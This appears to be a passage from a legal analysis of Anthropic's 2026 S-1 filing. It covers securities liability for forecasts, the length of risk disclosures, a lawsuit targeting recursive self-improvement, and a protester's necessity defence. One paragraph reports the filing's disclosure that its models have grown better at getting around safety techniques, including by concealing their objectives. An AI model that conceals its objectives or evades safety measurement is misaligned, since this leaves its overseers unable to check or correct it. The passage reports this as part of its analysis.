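False statements in a registration statement are much riskier than false statements in an interview. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained a significant falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company that states an opinion in a registration statement also asserts that it holds that opinion. If Anthropic's registration statement predicted a date for AGI that its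 leaders privately disbelieved, the prediction would therefore be a false statement, however vaguely AGI was defined.

The same law gives lawyers a reason to include every danger they can think of, since investors can't easily sue over a loss that the company warned them about. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. But the second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, whose quantum computers nobody expects to cause human extinction, so the length of a risk section reflects lawyers' caution more than the degree of danger.

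In its S-1, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline".

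Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger a good deal, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about risks to anybody else. Securities law partly explains this because, as The State of AI pointed out, it assumes that the worst outcome is financial and has no settled language for a product that might kill the shareholders. The same article noted that a public warning from Anthropic's researcher Hubinger would contradict any filing that understated the risk. The company's lawyers may have included the acknowledgement of internal concern to avoid such a contradiction.

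The plaintiffs quote a passage in which Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. Citing the amendment of 10 November, they say Anthropic wrote this "just this week", but Nolan had quoted the same words from the original filing two weeks earlier. The passage gives no probability, and harm too large to insure could still fall far short of extinction. Private insurers could not fully cover nuclear accidents in the 1950s either, and Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957.

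It is still a shrewd choice because it supports the remedy the plaintiffs want. Judges usually prefer to let a business carry on and make it pay for any damage afterwards. If nobody could pay for the damage, compensation would be inadequate and the case for preventing the harm would be stronger. This argument applies even to a disaster that nearly everyone survives.

The filing is far more reserved about timing than Amodei is. In published accounts of it, the closest thing to a forecast is a sentence that Anthropic added on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), quoted by Rijo in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that "we may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable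 to AI". This means that AI may soon be speeding up the company's research enough to trigger extra safety rules. That would be an early stage of the loop that Amodei described at Davos, but the sentence gives no date for powerful AI.

The missing date is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't believe its chief executive. Congress protects many forecasts by public companies from lawsuits, but it excluded those made in a first sale of shares, so a careful lawyer would cut "one to two years" even if everyone at the company believed it. The added sentence is better evidence of what Anthropic believes, because the company based it on its own internal estimates and chose the word "imminently" when it could be sued for getting it wrong.

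Anthropic's description of its plans may help the plaintiffs more than any forecast. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Recursive self-improvement is first on the plaintiffs' list of practices they call unlawful. They can show that Anthropic intends to do it without proving that Amodei's dates are right.

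### When a date would decide the case

Timing would matter much more to a protester on trial for blocking an AI company's entrance. She might plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. In California she would have to show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and reasonably believed her actions were necessary.

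An executive's forecast could help show that the defendant's belief was reasonable, whether or not the forecast was accurate. It would be less useful for proving an emergency. Judges have in mind something like a fire or a drowning child, and even a forecast of "one to two years" leaves time to lobby a legislature or go to court. The four non-profits' lawsuit makes her position harder because it is itself a legal alternative.
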